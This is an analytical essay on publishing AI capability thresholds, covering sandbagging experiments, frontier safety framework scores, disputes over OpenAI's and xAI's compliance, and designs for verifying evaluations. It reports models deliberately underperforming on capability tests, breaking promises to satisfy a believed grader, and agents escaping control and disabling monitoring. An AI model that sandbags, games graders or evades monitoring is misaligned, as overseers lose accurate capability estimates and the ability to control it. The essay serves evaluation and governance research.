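A rule in the prompt is hard to miss, and a model may take it as a hint or a trap. Højmark and colleagues show a hand-picked transcript in which GPT-5.5 noticed that a grader and a user wanted different code, treated the conflict as a test, and wrote what the user wanted. A rule from the training data raises less suspicion, but the model has to recall it without a reminder and see that it applies.

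Researchers can simulate the second route by training a finished model on invented memos, articles and papers that treat a claim as true. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task while its leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents never described how AI models respond to these incentives, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

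The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, while the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training, but a belief that appeared nowhere in the prompt greatly changed the later version's behaviour, and the effect grew as OpenAI trained the model for more reward.

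In early attempts, the models could state the new belief when asked but often failed to use it in a task, so the researchers changed their method to make the belief more prominent. They trained each copy on about 20 million tokens about the subject. A real threshold appears among everything else in a model's training data, so it may be less prominent.

#### The closest experiment so far

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) used documents that stated a numerical rule. In the documents' fictional world, a model that gets more than 10 of 20 data-analysis questions right goes through "sabotage-capability removal", after which it can no longer run code or check its results. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, ordinary data-analysis questions, with and without a note saying that the questions belonged to this test.

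With the note, Kimi deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions it could otherwise answer. After training on the documents, it did so for 96%. Without the note, it never did so, before or after training. When the researchers varied the fictional company or the wording of the note, the combined rate still rose from 47% to 86%.

These numbers are striking, but the prompt supplied most of what Kimi needed to underperform. It gave Kimi a goal, said that high scores on dangerous-capability tests would lead to changes that prevented it from pursuing that goal, and told it to hold back secretly on such tests. The note added that Kimi had 10 answers right so far and that the ceiling was 10. Together, the prompt and the note met every requirement in the table except control over the answers. A model in a real evaluation would rarely see a running total of its correct answers.

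The documents seem mainly to have made the threat believable. Before the training, Kimi's reasoning expressed doubt about the note in half of its attempts, and it often then answered honestly. After the training, it expressed doubt in about 1%. A published rule could have a similar effect, because a model that has read about it in many places has less reason to dismiss it as a trick. If so, publication helps a model underperform more by convincing it that the penalty is real than by giving it the exact number.

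A model has much less to lose under a real framework than under the fictional one, because crossing a threshold normally adds safeguards around the model without changing its abilities. The prompt also had to supply the motive. Haroen and colleagues first looked for the motive in 13 open models, using tests in which bad behaviour would have spared the model or its developer some harm. Suspecting that it was being watched did not reliably lead any of the models to hide bad behaviour.

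Training on documents doesn't always change behaviour either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 200 million tokens that presented cheating for reward as compatible with good behaviour, but the model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat. Kimi's training on the fictional test used only 220,000 tokens, but the note in its prompt referred directly to what it had learned.

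### Can writing about AI supply the motive?

Unlike a rule, which describes what a developer will do, the commentary around it describes what AI models do. Some of that commentary is about models that sandbag, and a model might learn to behave as it describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, which included sandbagging, deception and seeking power.

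| Training data | Bad choices, on questions the added documents covered | Bad choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

So training on text about AI does affect a model's choices. But adding more stories of bad behaviour made only a small difference, and none on questions the stories didn't cover, even though the added documents made up about 1% of the training data, a larger share than any framework will ever have.

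Some of the effect survived the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about well-behaved AI. After the later training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit the simple account that models copy their training text.

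The scenarios also measure which of two written options a small model picks, so they don't show whether it would lower its score on a biology test. Discussion of sandbagging could plausibly strengthen a model's motive to underperform, but the case that a published cut-off alone would do so is very weak.

### The comparison that would settle it

To test directly whether publication can contribute to underperformance, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that report a realistic rule, including its penalty and cut-off, and another copy on equally long documents about something else. Both copies would then take the same dangerous-capability test, with prompts that don't mention the rule. A lower score from the copy trained on the rule would show that publication can have this effect.

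Testing more copies of the model could separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the cut-off. One copy would read about the penalty without any cut-off, another would read that the cut-off is 40%, and a third that it is 60%. If the cut-off matters, the last two should score differently. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between two scores near 50% would require roughly 1,600 questions for each copy, or fewer if the copies answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right.

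Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Højmark and colleagues used the matched copies but studied promises and coding style. Haroen and colleagues used the numerical rule but put the motive and the ceiling in the prompt. Combining the two designs looks feasible for an open model, because Kimi needed little text.

A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret because the model might have no motive, have forgotten the rule, or not have connected it with the test. The researchers would therefore also have to check that the model could recall the rule when asked. Open models would probably show no difference at present, judging by the 13 that lacked a motive. A late o3 checkpoint would be a more demanding case because it responded strongly to what it believed the grader wanted, but only OpenAI can grant access to one.

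## What can outsiders check when the rule is public?

To check whether a developer kept to its rule, an outsider has to establish that the rule existed before the result, that the developer ran the tests it had promised, that the score is correct, and that the developer then put the promised safeguards in place. Publishing the rule settles the first point but only helps with the other three.

| What an outsider has to establish | What publication supplies | What else it takes |
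|---|---|---|
| The rule came before the result | A dated text that anyone can save | Nothing, if the text is specific enough |
| The developer ran the promised tests | A description to compare with the system card | Records of every run, or an observer |
| The score is correct | A claim that others can dispute | Transcripts, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
| The safeguards are in place | A list of what to look for | Tests of the public product, and an inspection inside the company |

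xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company's justification was that the line didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, so she isn't a neutral witness, but anyone can compare those scores with the rule. The scores don't reveal whether xAI made the later model more honest in general or only on this test.

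Outsiders find it harder to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later said that it had run more and that they confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. The public rule helped outsiders decide what to ask, but they could not verify Google's answer.

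To check a score, an auditor needs many transcripts. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 tasks and the cut-off is 50, but the developer wrongly marks five of the successes as failures and reports 47. An auditor who regrades 20 transcripts at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to regrade 45. The auditor also needs a complete log of runs, because regrading would not reveal a run that the developer left out.

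Customers can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but they can't see how well the company protects the model's weights or monitors its own staff's use of the model.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

A dated rule is little use to an outsider who can't tell what would break it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed how much the frameworks commit developers to do. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published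 its reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, triple the median.

| Area | Median | Score with every leading practice |
|---|---|---|
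| Governance, such as board oversight and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, since banks and nuclear operators worked out most governance practices long ago. They have less to copy for capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues suspect that good methods for analysing these risks may not exist yet.

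Their most important finding for outsiders is that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or judge whether it has kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it will accept in terms others can verify. Most promises to pause development contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so outsiders can hardly tell when a company has broken one.

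The scores measure what companies publish rather than how they behave, so a careless company that promises a lot will outscore a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The 54% figure shows that some company was willing to make each promise, but not that one company could keep them all. Sixteen of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the leading five. These companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

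An exact number isn't enough for a good score either. Magic, the start-up that set a cut-off of 50% on a coding benchmark, scored 11% overall.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, a California law that took effect in January and requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that reaching High in cybersecurity triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards.

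The critics thought a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI thought they were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a phrase it used in the system card published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI called the framework's own wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify what it meant. Outsiders therefore received the clarification at the same time as the result it affected, which fixing a rule in advance is supposed to prevent.

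The wording was probably unclear, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* presented the critics' reading as uncertain in 2025, when there was no dispute to win. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said in February that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

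OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy in opposite ways. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, but it applied that level's safeguards as a precaution. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, yet it concluded that the model didn't need the additional safeguards. A rule that specified who had the burden of proof would have settled much of the argument.

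No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the complaint. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not tell Nolan whether his office was investigating. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a developer releases a model.

The complaint led OpenAI to defend a specific reading of its rule, which critics used against the company five months later. In July, OpenAI models reportedly operated independently for days during the break-in at Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. But the definition of Critical refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston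 acknowledged that the flaws used in the break-in might not qualify.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began preparing another version of its framework in August, after the break-in and Astra's test results. There is no sign that the February complaint influenced this decision. Critics had enough information to make a precise accusation within a week, but they couldn't make OpenAI change course.

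### What a subpoena adds

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and bases the unfair competition claim partly on statements about safety that it says were misleading, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim.

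The state's investigation had already produced information that nobody could have found by reading a framework. The complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 occasions when its agents slipped out of its control during testing. Not all of these were confirmed attacks.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that discovery, in which a court can make each side hand over evidence, may produce a fuller account. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

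An inspector can confirm that a safeguard exists without learning whether it works. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An inspector with only a checklist could have marked monitoring as present and missed the problem.

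The state seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each company named in the suit would owe $200,000. The state also wants OpenAI ordered to change its practices and give up profits, and either order would be a bigger threat to the company than the penalties.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union already require large developers to produce safety frameworks, and New York will from January 2027.

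| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must disclose | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A public framework, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
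| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Under the code of practice, a framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, but it chooses those thresholds itself. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has weakened a commitment for good reason, and this requirement should help. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who report certain dangers.

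SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. A developer has to say how much it used outside evaluators, but one that used none could still comply. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, provided they explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general who investigates may therefore see more than the public can.

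The EU does more to make independent checks possible. A developer can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators to test models that pose systemic risk, with some exceptions. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. Signatories send their full frameworks to the office but have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator can check things that the public can't.

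The fines differ greatly in size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, about what Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Three per cent of its revenue is $600 million. California's fine is unlikely to persuade a developer to pause for weeks, though an official finding that the developer broke its own safety policy might hurt it more than the fine.

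Federal politicians could still override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for frameworks or independent verification. The leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump in September that promises "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary.

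### Rules written by the companies they bind

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rule also gives it a reason to write a rule that is easy to follow. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Stelling and colleagues also found the older policy more comprehensive, and assessed that one instead. If Gallagher is right, California can enforce the thinner framework but not the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the document outsiders know best.

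Companies can also rewrite a rule after seeing a result. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues note that the final framework, published in August, no longer included those thresholds. In several places, xAI had also changed what it "would" do to what it "may" do.

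Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise too. One had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". A change like this may reflect what a company has learned, and Anthropic at least published extensive reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0. Because all three companies had published the earlier versions, outsiders could see what had changed and ask why.

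Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher quotes, thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to choose them. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. She points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. If a company writes itself a weak rule, an auditor who checks the company against that rule will probably find that it complied.

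Auditors who check only procedure have similar limits. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company wrote a capability report and sent it to the right people, but the review did not cover whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

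Even the most exact public rule may offer little protection if nobody checks the scores themselves. If a developer commits to adding safeguards at a score of 50 and reports 47, an outsider can confirm that 47 is less than 50, but the rule's protection depends on whether 47 is accurate.

### If the rule were secret

All of this would be harder to check if the rule were secret. Suppose a developer privately sets a cut-off of 50, its model scores 52, and it moves the cut-off to 55. Outsiders see only that the company released the model and called it safe. An honest developer that had chosen 55 from the start would look the same. It couldn't prove that it hadn't moved the cut-off unless it had filed a dated copy of the rule with someone else, as researchers do when they pre-register a study.

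Employees also have less to appeal to when the rule is secret. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy worked mainly because staff knew the leadership had publicly backed its goals. A manager who wants to delay a release has a stronger case if the company has promised its customers and the state that it would delay.

Published promises also give courts something to compare with a company's conduct. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, an accusation he could hardly make if OpenAI had made none. But a company that fears being sued over its promises may make fewer of them. Laws that require a framework limit this, though a company can still write a vague one.

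A public rule also leaves plenty of discretion, as defenders of secrecy could point out. OpenAI used its discretion in February to decide what an unclear clause meant. But it had to give its reasons, and critics could test them against what its models did in July. Under a secret rule, OpenAI could have made the same decision without outsiders knowing the clause existed.

The Federal Reserve's secret stress-test models are a poor precedent for a secret threshold rule. The Fed hid its models from the banks it was testing and did not stand to profit from the results. An AI developer with a secret rule would be hiding it from everyone else while trying to pass the test itself.

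## Which parts of a rule should be published, and which held back?

A developer that writes its own rule knows the cut-off, so hiding it from the public does not stop the developer from aiming just below it. Such gaming gets harder when someone else makes the choices that are easy to adjust, such as how much effort to put into elicitation and which runs to count. Hiding the cut-off could still affect the model, which learns from public text. It is harder for a model to sandbag if it lacks the details it would need to underperform inconspicuously, or if testers can bring out the ability anyway.

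To compare the possible designs, suppose a rule requires safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 tasks, and a developer has a model whose true success rate on such tasks is 52%.

### Publish the rule, keep the questions

The developer can publish everything except the 100 tasks, which an outside body keeps. The US government's nuclear tests on Anthropic's models already work roughly like this. In its template for companies whose models trail the most advanced ones, METR proposes publishing warning scores for both private and public benchmarks.

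A developer that has never seen the test questions can't train its model to fail those specific questions, though it can still suppress the model's performance on the whole subject. The developer may also see the questions during the test if the model runs on its own servers. Under the EU's code of practice, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Evaluators mostly have to trust companies to keep this promise.

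Keeping the questions private also prevents the model from memorising the answers. It does little to stop the model from recognising a test, because the model can usually tell from the format.

The drawback is that outsiders can't judge whether the questions measure the danger or whether the testers graded the answers correctly. The EU code gives some of this job to the AI Office, which receives at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more. In the earlier example of five wrongly graded answers out of 100, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only 23% of the time.

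### Lodge the cut-off with a regulator

The developer can instead publish the threshold in words and give the number 50 to a regulator or auditor before the test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a similar arrangement. Companies that sign it must define "measurable" levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Their public summaries can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

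The deadlines depend on the release date, not the test date. A company has to approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, so the AI Office might not receive the rule until a week before release, quite possibly after the tests. If the company changes an existing rule, it has to record the date and its reasons, so the office would see that a cut-off had moved from 50 to 55. But if the rule is new, the office couldn't tell whether the company had chosen the cut-off after seeing the scores.

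Filing the number with a regulator keeps it out of the model's training data unless it leaks, but the developer still knows it, and the public has to rely on the regulator to check the result. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says it would be better for companies to publish the full text with only the dangerous details removed, but calls the summaries a significant improvement because several companies had published no framework at all.

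Hiding the cut-off from the developer too requires somebody else to choose it. A regulator could pick a number between 40 and 60 and reveal it after the test. In the earlier cost model, this discourages a developer from giving up real ability to avoid safeguards, but it encourages a developer that loses little by lowering its score to lower it further. Nobody appears to have tried this with a capability threshold.

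### Publish a fingerprint first and the rule afterwards

A developer can also prove that it fixed a rule before testing without revealing it until later.

1. The developer writes the full rule in a file, including the elicitation, the scoring and the cut-off of 50, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters, the file's fingerprint. Changing 50 to 55 would give a completely different string.
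3. It posts the fingerprint with a service that records the date independently.
4. The testers run the evaluation and publish the score.
5. The developer publishes the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be "hiding", so that nobody can learn the contents from the fingerprint, and "binding", so that the developer can't later produce a different file that matches. The random number keeps the contents hidden. Without it, anyone who had guessed the rest of the text could make a fingerprint for each whole-number cut-off from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

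A company can commit to a model in the same way, so that customers can check that it hasn't replaced the model that passed the audit. For a capability test, the company would have to commit before seeing the questions, because otherwise it could adjust the model to them first.

AI researchers already fingerprint their own rules. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the researchers recorded fingerprints of the data, the scoring program and the hypotheses before any model produced an answer, then ran each test once. After one early test, they found part of their scoring had been too lenient and stopped using those results as evidence. A developer could likewise commit to a bad rule, so it needs a way to correct mistakes openly. The procedure in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) allows changes if the researcher logs them with reasons, but any silent change voids the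 test.

The date needs separate proof. A fingerprint shows that a document hasn't changed since it was fingerprinted, but "it does not prove when", as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges that a date in a private log depends on trusting the researchers, and proposes a public timestamp service for the next study. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the researchers saved one rule at 21:32 and got the first result at 21:44, but they kept the record themselves and say that it "establishes order, not independence". Even a perfect timestamp wouldn't reveal an unofficial trial run the day before. A developer could also file several rules with different cut-offs and reveal only the convenient one, unless the registry required all of them to be revealed.

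With a fingerprint of the rule on file, the developer of the 52% model can still aim for a score below the 50% cut-off, but it can't claim after scoring 52% that the cut-off had always been 55%. The cut-off can't have been in the model's training data, though it may be in its successors'. Outsiders eventually learn the whole rule, but only after the test is over, when it is too late to object to a foolish cut-off such as 90%. Nobody appears to have used this method for a frontier model's capability threshold.

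| Design | When the developer learns the cut-off | When the regulator or auditor learns it | When the public learns it | Could the tested model have read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Before the test | Before the test | Before the test | Yes |
| Public rule, private questions | Before the test | Before the test | Before the test | Yes, but not the questions |
| Developer lodges the cut-off | Before the test | Before the test | Afterwards or never | Only after a leak |
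| Regulator chooses and withholds it | After the test | Before the test | After the test | Only after a leak |
| Fingerprint | Before the test | After the test, unless it gets a copy | After the test | Only after a leak |
| Full secrecy | Before the test | Never | Never | Only after a leak |

The developer learns the cut-off before the test in every design except the one where the regulator chooses the cut-off. The other designs therefore change the test or its consequences, and most of them work even if the whole rule is published.

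### Leave a margin below the line

If safeguards should be in place by the time a model reaches 50, the developer can act at a lower score. Google DeepMind calls such a point an "alert threshold", meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the company next assesses it. The company may move the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model's abilities are still far from the critical level. In the example, a developer with an alert threshold of 40 could see a score of 44 and raise the threshold to 46. That might correct a badly placed threshold, but it also lets the developer change the threshold after seeing the result.

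The EU code also requires a margin to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get round. The European Commission does not set the size of the margin, but companies have to give the AI Office the details and justify their choice. According to the Commission, the companies that signed the code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place to compare margins.

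Suppose outside testers usually score four points higher with a model than its developer does, and later improvements add another three points before the next assessment. The effective threshold is then 43. If the developer must also allow for chance by showing with 95% confidence that the model is below 43, the model must solve no more than 34 of the 100 tasks.

To get below that line, the developer of the 52% model has to take about 18 points off its score instead of three, and a model that underperforms on its own initiative has to aim for about 27 instead of 41. Outsiders with a decent forecast of the honest score are more likely to notice a shortfall that large. But if lowering the score has no downside for the developer, it will lower the score further, because publishing the margin tells it where the new line is. The lower line also means that many harmless models will need safeguards.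 A model with a true success rate of 40% would score 34 or less only about 13% of the time.

Testers can also learn more about how far a model is from the threshold by adding easier tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. A model that fails every task at the critical level but has just begun to solve the easier ones needs retesting sooner than one that fails both kinds.

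### Require proof of inability

Like Anthropic's 2025 policy, METR's template puts the burden of proof on the developer. Testers have to show that a model can't do a task even after the kind of work an attacker might do on a stolen copy, including training it to attempt harmful tasks. If they can't rule out a dangerous ability, the developer adds the safeguards or halts. An outside organisation reviews the evidence alongside the company's own committee and takes part in the final decision.

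A developer could undermine this by repeating the test until it gets lucky. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether AI research agents have made real discoveries, offers a useful defence. The evaluator sets a total error allowance in advance, and each audit uses up part of that allowance once it starts, even if the audit is never finished. A claimed gain counts only if the lower end of its confidence interval clears a set minimum, and unresolved checks make the result inconclusive.

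For the 50% rule, a single test with a 5% allowance requires a score of 41 or less. If the developer wants up to four tests, each gets an allowance of 1.25%, so the option to retest tightens the requirement to 38 or less.

This requirement puts pressure on the developer, but it does not stop a model from sandbagging. A model that hides its ability produces the low score that the developer needs as proof. The requirement protects against this only if the elicitation is good enough to overcome the underperformance.

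### Raise the safeguards gradually

The incentive to score 49 comes largely from the jump in cost at 50, which is 30 in the cost model. A regulator could instead require safeguards that grow steadily stronger between 40 and 60, with each point adding 1.5 to the cost. An AI model that scores 55 would then need safeguards costing 22.5.

This is the same expected cost a developer faced in the cost model when the line was hidden somewhere between 40 and 60. If the developer cares only about average outcomes, the two designs give it the same incentives, but the sliding scale is completely public, so anyone can check whether the safeguards match the score. Both designs also share a weakness, because a developer that can lower its score for 0.5 a point will lower it all the way to 40.

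Real safeguards are hard to divide so finely. A developer could start monitoring use at 40, restrict access to vetted customers at 50 and protect the weights against state attackers at 60, but each step would create a smaller cliff. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are steps of this kind, set below the company's critical levels. They cover significant risks from weapons, AI research and misaligned behaviour, but not yet from cyber attacks. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the remaining risk. At a critical level, that assessment must also draw on a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The EU code also lets companies strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable.

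Singh and colleagues propose a licence whose value depends on the strength of the evidence. They tested it on models that classify pictures of birds, with a fee of 15 and the licence's value capped at 250. A model that met the requirement built up a licence worth the full 250, while one that didn't never recovered the fee. Nobody seems to have tried the idea on dangerous capabilities.

It could be adapted to the 50% rule as follows. The licence's value starts at 15, the amount of the fee. That value rises by 10% each time the model fails a task and falls by 10% each time the model solves one.

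| Tasks solved out of 100 | Value of the licence | Gain or loss after the fee of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 11 | −4 |
| 45 | 25 | +10 |
| 41 | 55 | +40 |
| 33 or fewer | 250 (the cap) | +235 |

A developer whose model scores just under the threshold loses money, because a score of 49 is poor evidence that the model is really below 50%. But every further task the model fails makes the licence more valuable, so a developer that can lower the score cheaply earns more by doing so than it would under a plain cut-off. A model that wanted its developer to have the licence would have the same reason to keep underperforming.

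### Use several tests at once

METR's template requires a model to score below the line on every listed benchmark. If a developer trains away its model's ability on one test, the model may still score above the line on another, and a model that underperforms deliberately to look harmless has to do so consistently across different kinds of task. The earlier example of mixing two failing models shows that a checklist also has gaps, so averages need checking as well as individual scores.

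Using both public and private tests can reveal whether a developer has trained a model towards the public one. If a model scores 47% on the public tasks and 58% on equally difficult private ones, the developer may have trained it to score lower on the public tasks. With 100 tasks in each set, though, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, which happens fairly often by chance. With 400 in each, the same gap is about 3.1 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

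Outsiders lose nothing if the developer publishes all the results and the method of combining them. Honest developers face false alarms, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would reach 50% on at least one of three independent tests nearly half the time.

### Let outside evaluators choose their methods

A developer's easiest way to stay under a capability threshold is to stop elicitation early. An outside team that chooses its own prompts, tools and extra training removes that option. It can also use methods for detecting sandbagging that the developer didn't plan for, and tests that nobody has described in public. This is the only design here that directly addresses both under-elicitation by the developer and sandbagging by the model.

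The evidence on pre-registration favoured complete plans over vague ones, but a complete plan matters most for people who would gain from a particular result. The developer should therefore have to commit to its elicitation methods in advance, while evaluators who gain nothing from a low score can be left free to follow up whatever they find. The rule must specify whose score counts. If the developer gets 47 and the outside team gets 54, the developer must apply safeguards under a rule that uses the higher score.

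The evaluators need far more than the public version of the model. The EU code lists access to a version with the fewest safeguards, access to the model's internal activity where appropriate, enough computing power for repeat runs, and enough time. It suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company, with agreed rights to see what its senior staff see when doing similar work. To discourage evaluators from going easy on a future client or employer, it suggests rotating them, making them wait before they join a company they have assessed, and having them disclose conflicts of interest. Banking supervisors and auditors already work under similar rules.

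Current practice falls well short of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access depends on the developer's discretion, is often limited to querying the model from outside, and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. Government institutes in the US and UK, along with METR and Apollo Research, have sometimes had deeper access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. According to OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company's own advisory group decides when to request deeper evaluations of a model that automated tests suggest may be near a critical level.

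The exceptions in the EU code leave gaps too. A company can skip outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

Even when access is good, outsiders who can't see the evaluators' methods have to trust the evaluators. Evaluators can reduce the need for this trust by publishing their methods after the test, with the dangerous details removed. The result is also less predictable for the developer, which can't know in advance how much capability a skilled team will draw out of its model.

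### Keep the rule out of the training data

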